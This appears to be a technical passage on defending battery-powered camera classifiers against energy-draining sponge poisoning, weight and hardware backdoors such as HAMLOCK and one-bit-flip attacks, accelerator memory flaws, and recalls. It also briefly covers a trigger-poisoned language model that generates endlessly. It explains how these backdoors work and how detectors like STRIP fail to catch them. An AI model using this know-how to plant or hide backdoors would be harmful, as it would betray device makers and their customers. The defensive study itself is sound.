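The repair worked well on two of these models but barely at all on the traffic-sign model. If the penalty is too strong, neurons can get stuck at zero and accuracy collapses. The repair also took 100 epochs, as many as the original training, so owners who outsourced training because of its cost can't afford the repair either. Cinà and colleagues advise them to discard the model.

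On CelebA, the repaired VGG16 uses less energy than the honestly trained one and is slightly more accurate. This suggests that a camera maker whose chip skips zeros could order training with the reversed term from the start to extend battery life.

Repairs that need less computation failed against sponge poisoning. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested several, stopping each one once accuracy had fallen by 5%. They also tested the repairs against their own attack, SkipSponge, which changes only the biases of a trained model. The figures show the extra energy ResNet-18 used on CIFAR-10.

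| Defence | Sponge poisoning | SkipSponge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 3.0% |
| Random noise on the convolutional weights | 22.5% | 2.9% |
| Negative noise on the biases | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Cutting off large biases | 22.7% | −0.1% |
| Removing positive biases, then fine-tuning | 22.7% | 0.8% |

Sponge poisoning alters every kind of parameter, so changing the biases doesn't undo it. Fine-tuning with strong weight decay lowered energy use but also reduced accuracy.

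Pruning may work better when it removes weights or whole neurons. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) reports that it greatly reduced the attack's effect. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give the figures as roughly 4 times the normal energy before pruning and 1.3 times after. For energy to rise fourfold in Cinà and colleagues' simulator, an honestly trained model would need an energy ratio of 0.25 or less. That is far below any ratio they measured, so these figures don't apply to their image classifiers.

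### Attacks on finished weights

An attacker who can write to the weights file but not interfere with training can use SkipSponge. It raises biases in the layers before each ReLU so that fewer values fall below zero. After each change, the attacker checks accuracy and energy use, and undoes the change if it lowers accuracy too much or reduces energy use. The attack needs very little data. Five CIFAR-10 images were enough to raise VGG-16's energy use by 3.3%.

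The increases in energy use ranged from 1.4% to 13.1%. The largest was for an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. te Lintelo and colleagues were the first to try energy attacks on image generators, where SkipSponge raised energy use by about 5% and sponge poisoning raised it by at most 1.5%.

SkipSponge is a poor attack on a camera's classifier. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's energy use by 3% and lowered its accuracy by 5 points. When the researchers limited the accuracy loss to one point, the same loss sponge poisoning causes, SkipSponge raised energy use by 2.1%, compared with 22.6% for sponge poisoning. Its main advantage is being harder to detect. In a VGG-16 network, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations by 10% to 50% in every layer, while SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and altered others by a few points.

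### Triggers, detectors and language models

An energy attack can also depend on a trigger. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor in ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 that raises energy use on zero-skipping hardware only when the input image contains the trigger. Measuring energy on ordinary photographs can't reveal this backdoor because the photographs don't contain the trigger, which is also why an accuracy test can't reveal an ordinary backdoor.

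For object detectors, speed is the bigger worry. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. This takes up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes, which is 44,850 for 300 boxes and about 4.5 million for 3,000. The survey lists a backdoor that prolongs this step on pictures that contain the trigger. A maker who ships a detector should limit the number of boxes before the comparison starts. Many programs limit only the number of boxes in the output, which doesn't shorten the comparison if the limit is applied afterward.

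A language model on a phone has no ceiling like $1/r$, because each extra word requires another pass through the network. The survey describes an attack that poisoned less than 1% of the training data and made a model generate text endlessly when its input contained the trigger. A fixed limit on output length stops this, but the limit has to be tight. Of 1,455 public translation models that one team checked, 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words). If a normal translation has 25 tokens, a limit of 500 still lets an attacker multiply the work by 20.

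*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an attack on spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. The attacker alters the inputs, not the training. The paper estimates energy use on Intel's specialised Loihi chip but does not measure it there.

### A measurement procedure for the camera

The camera maker needs a power meter, one camera and at least two reference models. Someone with no connection to the trainer trains the reference models on the same photographs, using the delivered model's architecture but different random seeds. Paying for these extra training runs is realistic for a small network but not for a large one. A public model of the same architecture is a poor substitute, since the energy ratio of an honestly trained model depends on the data.

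1. He finds out what the attack could cost on his chip. He takes a reference model, raises its biases until almost every activation is positive, and measures its energy use on the camera. Its answers will be useless, but the chip performs the same operations without the zeros. If energy use barely changes, sponge poisoning has little to gain on this chip, and he can skip the next step.
2. He counts the non-zero activations in each layer of the delivered model and of the reference models, using the same photographs. This needs only a computer. Ordinary sponge poisoning should stand out clearly.
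3. He installs the compiled 8-bit files on the same camera, because rounding can turn very small activations back into zeros. He puts the meter in the camera's power supply instead of relying on a battery display, turns off the radio and the infrared lamp, and fixes the chip's clock speed if he can.
4. He keeps the room at a constant temperature and runs the camera until the chip's temperature is steady before he records anything. Temperature alone can distort energy readings, and a hot chip may slow itself down. He later repeats the test at the highest temperature the camera must withstand.
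5. He runs the same 5,000 photographs through the delivered model and a reference model, one after the other, and records the energy and time per picture. He repeats this at least ten times and reverses the order each time, so that slow changes in the equipment affect both models equally.

For each pair of runs, let $d$ be the delivered model's energy per picture minus the reference model's. With $n$ pairs, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s$, he accepts the model if

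$$\bar d + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \leq m.$$

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, with $t = 1.83$ for ten pairs. The margin $m$ is the largest increase he will tolerate. It must exceed the normal difference between two reference models, or he will reject honest work.

Suppose the reference model uses 50 millijoules per picture and the margin is 5%, or 2.5 millijoules. The delivered model uses 1.0 millijoule more on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The left side is $1.0 + 1.83 \times 0.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.46$, so the model passes. With the same average but a standard deviation of 4.0, the left side would be about 3.3 and the model would fail. The maker would then have to improve the measuring equipment or make more runs. The rule is strict so that imprecise measurements don't help a bad model pass.

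An attacker can still raise the classifier's energy use by the full 5% margin. If the classifier accounts for 40% of the camera's energy, this shortens a 180-day battery life by about four days. A 22% increase like the one in the simulator would add 11 millijoules per picture and fail the test by far exceeding the margin.

The same rule works for the average time per picture. The maker should also look at the slowest 1% of pictures, here 50 of them, and require every picture to finish before the camera's deadline. A plain classifier does nearly the same work on every picture, so he should investigate if a few are very slow. If the network has early exits, he should also compare how many pictures leave at each one, because Gu and colleagues list a form of sponge poisoning that keeps pictures from leaving early.

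A model can fail the test without having been poisoned, because the trainer may have used a different step size or stopped training at a different point, and either could change the number of zeros. Replaying part of the training run can expose an altered loss function. The maker can refuse a model that drains the battery without proving intent, as long as the contract specifies the margin and the test.

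## Guarding the model on the device

A model whose file passes every test can still misbehave in the camera, because the chip and memory also affect its output. An attacker can build part of a backdoor into the chip, or change the weights after the camera has loaded them.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor divided between the model's weights and the chip. The attacker alters one to three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when the picture contains the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel square. The rest of the network still classifies the picture correctly, but the chip contains a small extra circuit, called a hardware Trojan, that monitors those neurons. When all of them pass their thresholds, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's class above the others.

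The table gives results for four image datasets. The first column of figures gives the largest loss among all networks and versions tested.

| Data | Loss of clean accuracy, at most | Attack success, model alone | On the malicious chip, one neuron | On the malicious chip, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 points | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 1.0 points | up to 0.2% | 100% | 97% |
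| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 points | up to 0.6% | 100% | 94–96% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2.8 points | 0.1% | 100% | 93–97% |

The detectors Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of the altered models. Neural Cleanse could not detect the trigger because the trigger changes no answers until the model runs on the malicious chip. After fine-tuning and pruning to clean the models, the one-neuron version of the backdoor still worked every time and the three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time. In one test, the defender had pictures with the real trigger, but further training on them did not help because the model already classified them correctly.

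The extra circuits take up at most 0.1% of the area of the three chip designs tested. They add at most 0.05% to the power use of two designs and 3.4% to that of the third, which draws only 0.7 milliwatts. These figures come from a design tool, since nobody manufactured the chips. Amgain and colleagues expect ordinary variation between chips to hide such small differences. A counter in the circuit could also keep the backdoor inactive until the device has processed a set number of pictures, long after the acceptance test.

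The attack makes a strong assumption, that the attacker has access to the weights and also to the chip's design, its manufacture or the software that prepares models for it. A contractor who only delivers weights would need an accomplice there. The assumption is easier to meet when one firm has both kinds of access. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the customer trains an honest model, and the chip's manufacturer alters the neurons while preparing the model for the chip. A camera maker who uses the chip vendor's compiler gives a dishonest vendor the same opportunity. However, the experiments used 32-bit models, and most versions of the circuit read the exponent of a floating-point number, which an 8-bit integer doesn't have. A circuit that compares integers would probably work, but the experiments didn't include one.

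A malicious chip may not need altered weights to backdoor a model. *Evil from Within* (2023) demonstrates such a backdoor on a commercial board with a reprogrammable chip. Because the backdoor lies wholly in the hardware, checking the stored model can't reveal it.

In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, who helped develop HAMLOCK, recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) proposes adding a trusted, reprogrammable section to a chip to monitor the rest. A camera maker who buys standard chips can do little of this. But if he has a picture that fooled a camera, he can test it with the same 8-bit weights on another manufacturer's processor, where HAMLOCK's model would answer correctly.

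### A model that one changed bit turns malicious

An 8-bit chip stores the weight 0.125 from the earlier example as the integer 25, or 00011001 in binary. The leftmost bit counts for −128. If it changes from 0 to 1, the integer becomes −103 and the weight becomes −0.515, a large value in a layer whose largest weight is 0.635.

An attacker can sometimes change a bit in memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same part of a memory chip repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes a nearby bit. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing one bit this way is practical, but changing several chosen bits is very difficult. It therefore studies an attacker who also trains the model, producing two versions together: a harmless one to deliver and a malicious one that differs from it in as few bits as possible.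 Flipping those bits on the device turns the harmless version into the malicious one, which misclassifies one particular picture without a trigger added to it.

| Data and network, at 8 bits | Bits to change in an honest model | Bits to change in a prepared model | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 1.17 | 95.37% | 92.06% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.8 | 1.04 | 93.64% | 89.03% |
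| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 5.8 | 1.02 | 73.14% | 72.89% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 68.4 | 1.15 | 74.16% | 74.09% |

A backdoor detector flagged none of 100 prepared models in any setting. Fine-tuning on 128 clean pictures helped more, cutting the success rate of the planned change from nearly 100% to between 21% and 51%. But an attacker using another bit-flip method could still succeed on the fine-tuned ResNet-18 by changing about 5 bits, compared with 38 in an honestly trained model.

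Dong and colleagues counted the bits that differed between the two versions and reported no changes in physical memory. Their attack is also poorly suited to cameras, because two photographs of the same scene are never identical. Targeting four pictures at once required changing about 6 bits and lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 75.6%.

Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, reports that the researchers behind OneFlip, a newer attack of this kind, consider it a danger to vehicles and medical equipment, but that nobody has yet seen it used in a real attack. Bits also change by accident. *The Fault in Our Chips*, by Kundu, Das and colleagues, lists voltage fluctuations, radiation and ageing among the causes. A changed weight is therefore a reason to reload the model, but it doesn't prove an attack.

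### Accelerators that act for malicious programs

An operating system prevents each program from reading or changing other programs' memory. An AI accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the model, often works outside these restrictions. In a confused deputy attack, a malicious program gets the accelerator to read or write memory that the program itself isn't allowed to access.

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) studied accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. It estimates that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices. In a talk with the same title, Danduri explains one cause: all programs share a single set of tables that tells the accelerator where to find data in memory, and the accelerator can't identify which program sent a command.

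If a malicious program can use the flaw to make the accelerator write to another program's memory, it could change the camera's weights after the camera has checked them, and it wouldn't be limited to one bit. Neither the paper's summary nor the talk mentions an attack on stored weights, so this is an inference. The attacker must first get a program running on the camera. That is harder than on a phone, where people install apps all the time, but a flaw in the camera's network software could make it possible.

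Danduri and Machiry propose checking the accelerator's memory requests. In a simulator, these checks added about 15% to the running time. Until chips do this, the camera maker depends on suppliers' updates. Intel (2026), for instance, released fixes in May for flaws in its accelerator drivers that could give an attacker extra privileges or stop the device from working. The maker's update system therefore has to cover drivers and firmware as well as the model.

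### Checking the software and the weights

Secure boot protects the camera's software from the moment the camera starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature of the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the application. The application checks the signature on the weights before loading them, so the camera does not load a model that an attacker has swapped into its storage.

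The check at loading takes little time. If the camera's processor can hash 50 megabytes a second, hashing a 4-megabyte model takes 0.08 seconds. The weak point is the permanent code, which a maker can't replace with an update. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers at Kaspersky had found a flaw in the start-up code of several Qualcomm chips, which in some cases could give an attacker full control of the device.

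Signature checks at loading also don't protect weights that are already in memory. *SeDA* (2025) describes accelerators that use a Merkle tree to check the data they read from off-chip memory. They keep the top value of the tree on the chip, so an attacker can't substitute an old copy of the data. This requires extra circuits and memory traffic, and the device maker has to choose a chip that supports it.

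On an ordinary chip, software can hash the weights again at intervals. A camera that classifies one picture a minute could do this before every picture, which would take 0.08 seconds a minute under the same assumption. If the hash does not match, the camera reloads the weights from storage and records the event. The check must read the copy of the weights that the accelerator uses, and it fails if the attacker controls the program running it. It also misses any bit that changes between the check and the classification.

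Stronger isolation can slow programs down. *ACAI* (2023) uses confidential computing on Arm processors to protect a program's use of an accelerator. On average, it added 49 times the normal running time in its encrypted mode and 0.7 times in its protected mode. The tests ran on a simulator of a far more capable processor than the camera's, so they don't provide an estimate of the overhead on a small device.

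Attestation lets the maker check a camera remotely. The maker's server sends a random number, and a protected part of the camera signs it together with the hashes of the software and the model. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a lightweight attestation scheme designed for very small devices. However, attestation depends on the chip's secrets. The New Indian Express reports a flaw in AMD server processors, since fixed, that allowed malicious cloud providers to forge attestations.

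Microsoft recommends combining attestation with evidence of where the model came from, because an uncompromised device can still run a poisoned model. A model altered by HAMLOCK would pass the hash checks and attestation if its neurons were changed before the maker signed the file.

### What STRIP would cost the camera

Input monitors look for triggers while the device is in use. STRIP, a monitor from 2019, blends each incoming picture with several clean photographs and classifies every blend. For an ordinary picture, the answers should vary with the photograph mixed in. If a strong trigger survives the blending, the model keeps giving the attacker's class. STRIP measures the variation as the average entropy over $N$ blends,

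$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k},$$

where $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for blend $n$. A low value raises an alarm.

Each blend needs another pass through the network. In the earlier battery example, the classifier uses 40% of the camera's energy and the battery lasts 180 days. If the camera checks a share $q$ of its pictures, with $N$ blends for each, its energy use is multiplied by $1 + 0.4Nq$, not counting the energy used for blending.

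| Blends per checked picture | Pictures checked | Energy use of the whole camera | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 180 days |
| 10 | All | 5 times | 36 days |
| 100 | All | 41 times | 4.4 days |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4 times | 129 days |

Classifying 100 blends at 20 milliseconds each takes two seconds. Storing 100 uncompressed colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 15 megabytes, almost four times the size of a 4-megabyte model. Checking a random 1% of pictures saves energy, but an attacker who appears in five pictures would escape the check 95% of the time. Checking the pictures taken when a motion sensor responds makes more sense.

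Even then, STRIP may not detect much. When Amgain and colleagues tested it on HAMLOCK running with the malicious circuits, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Its AUC was little better against DFBA, a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights, at between 0.48 and 0.63. On CIFAR-10, STRIP flagged about one clean picture in ten, which would mean about 140 false alarms a day at one picture a minute.

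Two monitors that examine the inside of the network, TED and IBD-PSC, did much better against DFBA, with AUCs of 0.89 or higher, but they also failed on HAMLOCK's model without the malicious chip. Both are hard to run on a camera. Amgain and colleagues left TED out of their ImageNet tests because it was extremely slow and needed too much storage. IBD-PSC needs normalisation layers, which a converter often merges into neighbouring layers. The maker could run both monitors on a server with the full-precision model and send only suspicious pictures there, but this would miss a backdoor that works only at 8 bits. *TERMon* (2026) instead builds a monitor into the edge device's hardware.

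### A second model from another source

A second model is easier to fit on the camera than STRIP. If it is the same size as the first, it needs another 4 megabytes and one extra pass per picture, which shortens the battery life to 129 days. Running it on a tenth of the pictures leaves 173 days. The maker should get the second model from a different trainer who uses different data, because two models trained on the same poisoned photographs can learn the same backdoor. A separate model could also expose HAMLOCK, since its neurons wouldn't send the signal that triggers the malicious circuit. This fails if the chip vendor's compiler alters both models.

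Models that nobody has tampered with also disagree. If each is 95% accurate and they make mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on 9.5% of pictures, or about 137 a day at one picture a minute. Real models share many mistakes, so the number should be lower, but still too high to raise an alarm every time. The camera could treat a disagreement as urgent when the motion sensor detects movement, the main model outputs "empty scene", and the second model outputs "person".

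### Logs, staged rollout and rollback

If someone finds a backdoor after the cameras have shipped, the maker needs to know which model each camera was running when it failed. The camera can record the time, the model's hash, the driver version and the class scores for each picture. At 100 bytes per picture and one picture a minute, a 180-day log takes about 26 megabytes. Pictures would be more useful to an investigator, but they show customers' homes, so the camera should keep only a few, encrypted and for a short time.

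The maker can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a small group of cameras first. If a fault affects 1% of cameras, a first group of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected camera. This works for crashes and compatibility problems, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor if the attacker waits to use it until every camera has the update.

Each camera should also keep a second, working model in storage to use if an update fails. If a backdoor is found, the previous model from the same trainer is a poor backup because it may contain the same backdoor. The model from another source can also serve as the backup, even if it is less accurate.

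A camera should refuse older model versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed model with a known backdoor. This also prevents the maker from rolling back to a safe older model, but the maker can give that model a new, higher version number and sign it again.

### Recall when some cameras are offline

Suppose a customer reports that a burglar wearing a strange sticker walked past a camera without setting off the alarm. The maker could proceed as follows:

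1. He reproduces the failure on a spare camera and then runs the same compiled weights, or an exact emulation of them, on another manufacturer's processor. If both fail, the fault is in the model. If only the camera fails, he has to investigate the chip, the compiler and rounding differences between processors.
2. He uses the logs, attestations and bills of materials to find every camera with that model, along with other products whose models came from the same training run.
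3. He sends out a small settings change that makes the cameras raise an alarm at any movement, whatever the classifier answers. Customers get more false alarms, but the sticker stops working.
4. He installs a replacement from another trainer, in stages but faster than usual. He then asks each camera for a new attestation, because sending an update doesn't prove that the camera installed it.

Replacing the model may also disable HAMLOCK, because the new neurons don't signal the trigger unless the vendor's compiler alters them again. Removing a backdoor that is wholly in the chip requires new hardware. To fix an ordinary chip flaw, the device maker may have to wait for the supplier, and the fix may reach only some devices. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw that let programs read data other programs had left in a graphics processor's memory. Trail of Bits retested Apple's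 products in January 2024 and found that only some had a fix.

Cameras that seldom go online keep the backdoor longer. Suppose the maker has sold 100,000 cameras, of which 80,000 are always online, 15,000 each have a one-in-thirty chance of connecting on any day, and 5,000 never connect. Thirty days after the maker releases a fix, about 10,400 cameras still have the backdoor. After 90 days, about 5,700 do, and the number never falls below 5,000.

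The maker needs another way to deliver updates to these cameras. A customer could download the signed update to a phone and pass it to the camera over a local connection, and the camera would check the signature itself. The maker could also adapt Microsoft's suggestion that a device's permission to use sensitive files should expire unless someone renews it. For example, after 60 days without contact, the camera could switch to raising an alarm at any movement. An attacker who blocks the connection could then cause false alarms but couldn't keep the backdoor working indefinitely.

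The maker has to put the expiry rule in the software before the camera ships, since he can't add it later to a camera that never connects. Without the rule, he has to write to the owners of the 5,000 cameras and offer a replacement or an update by memory card.
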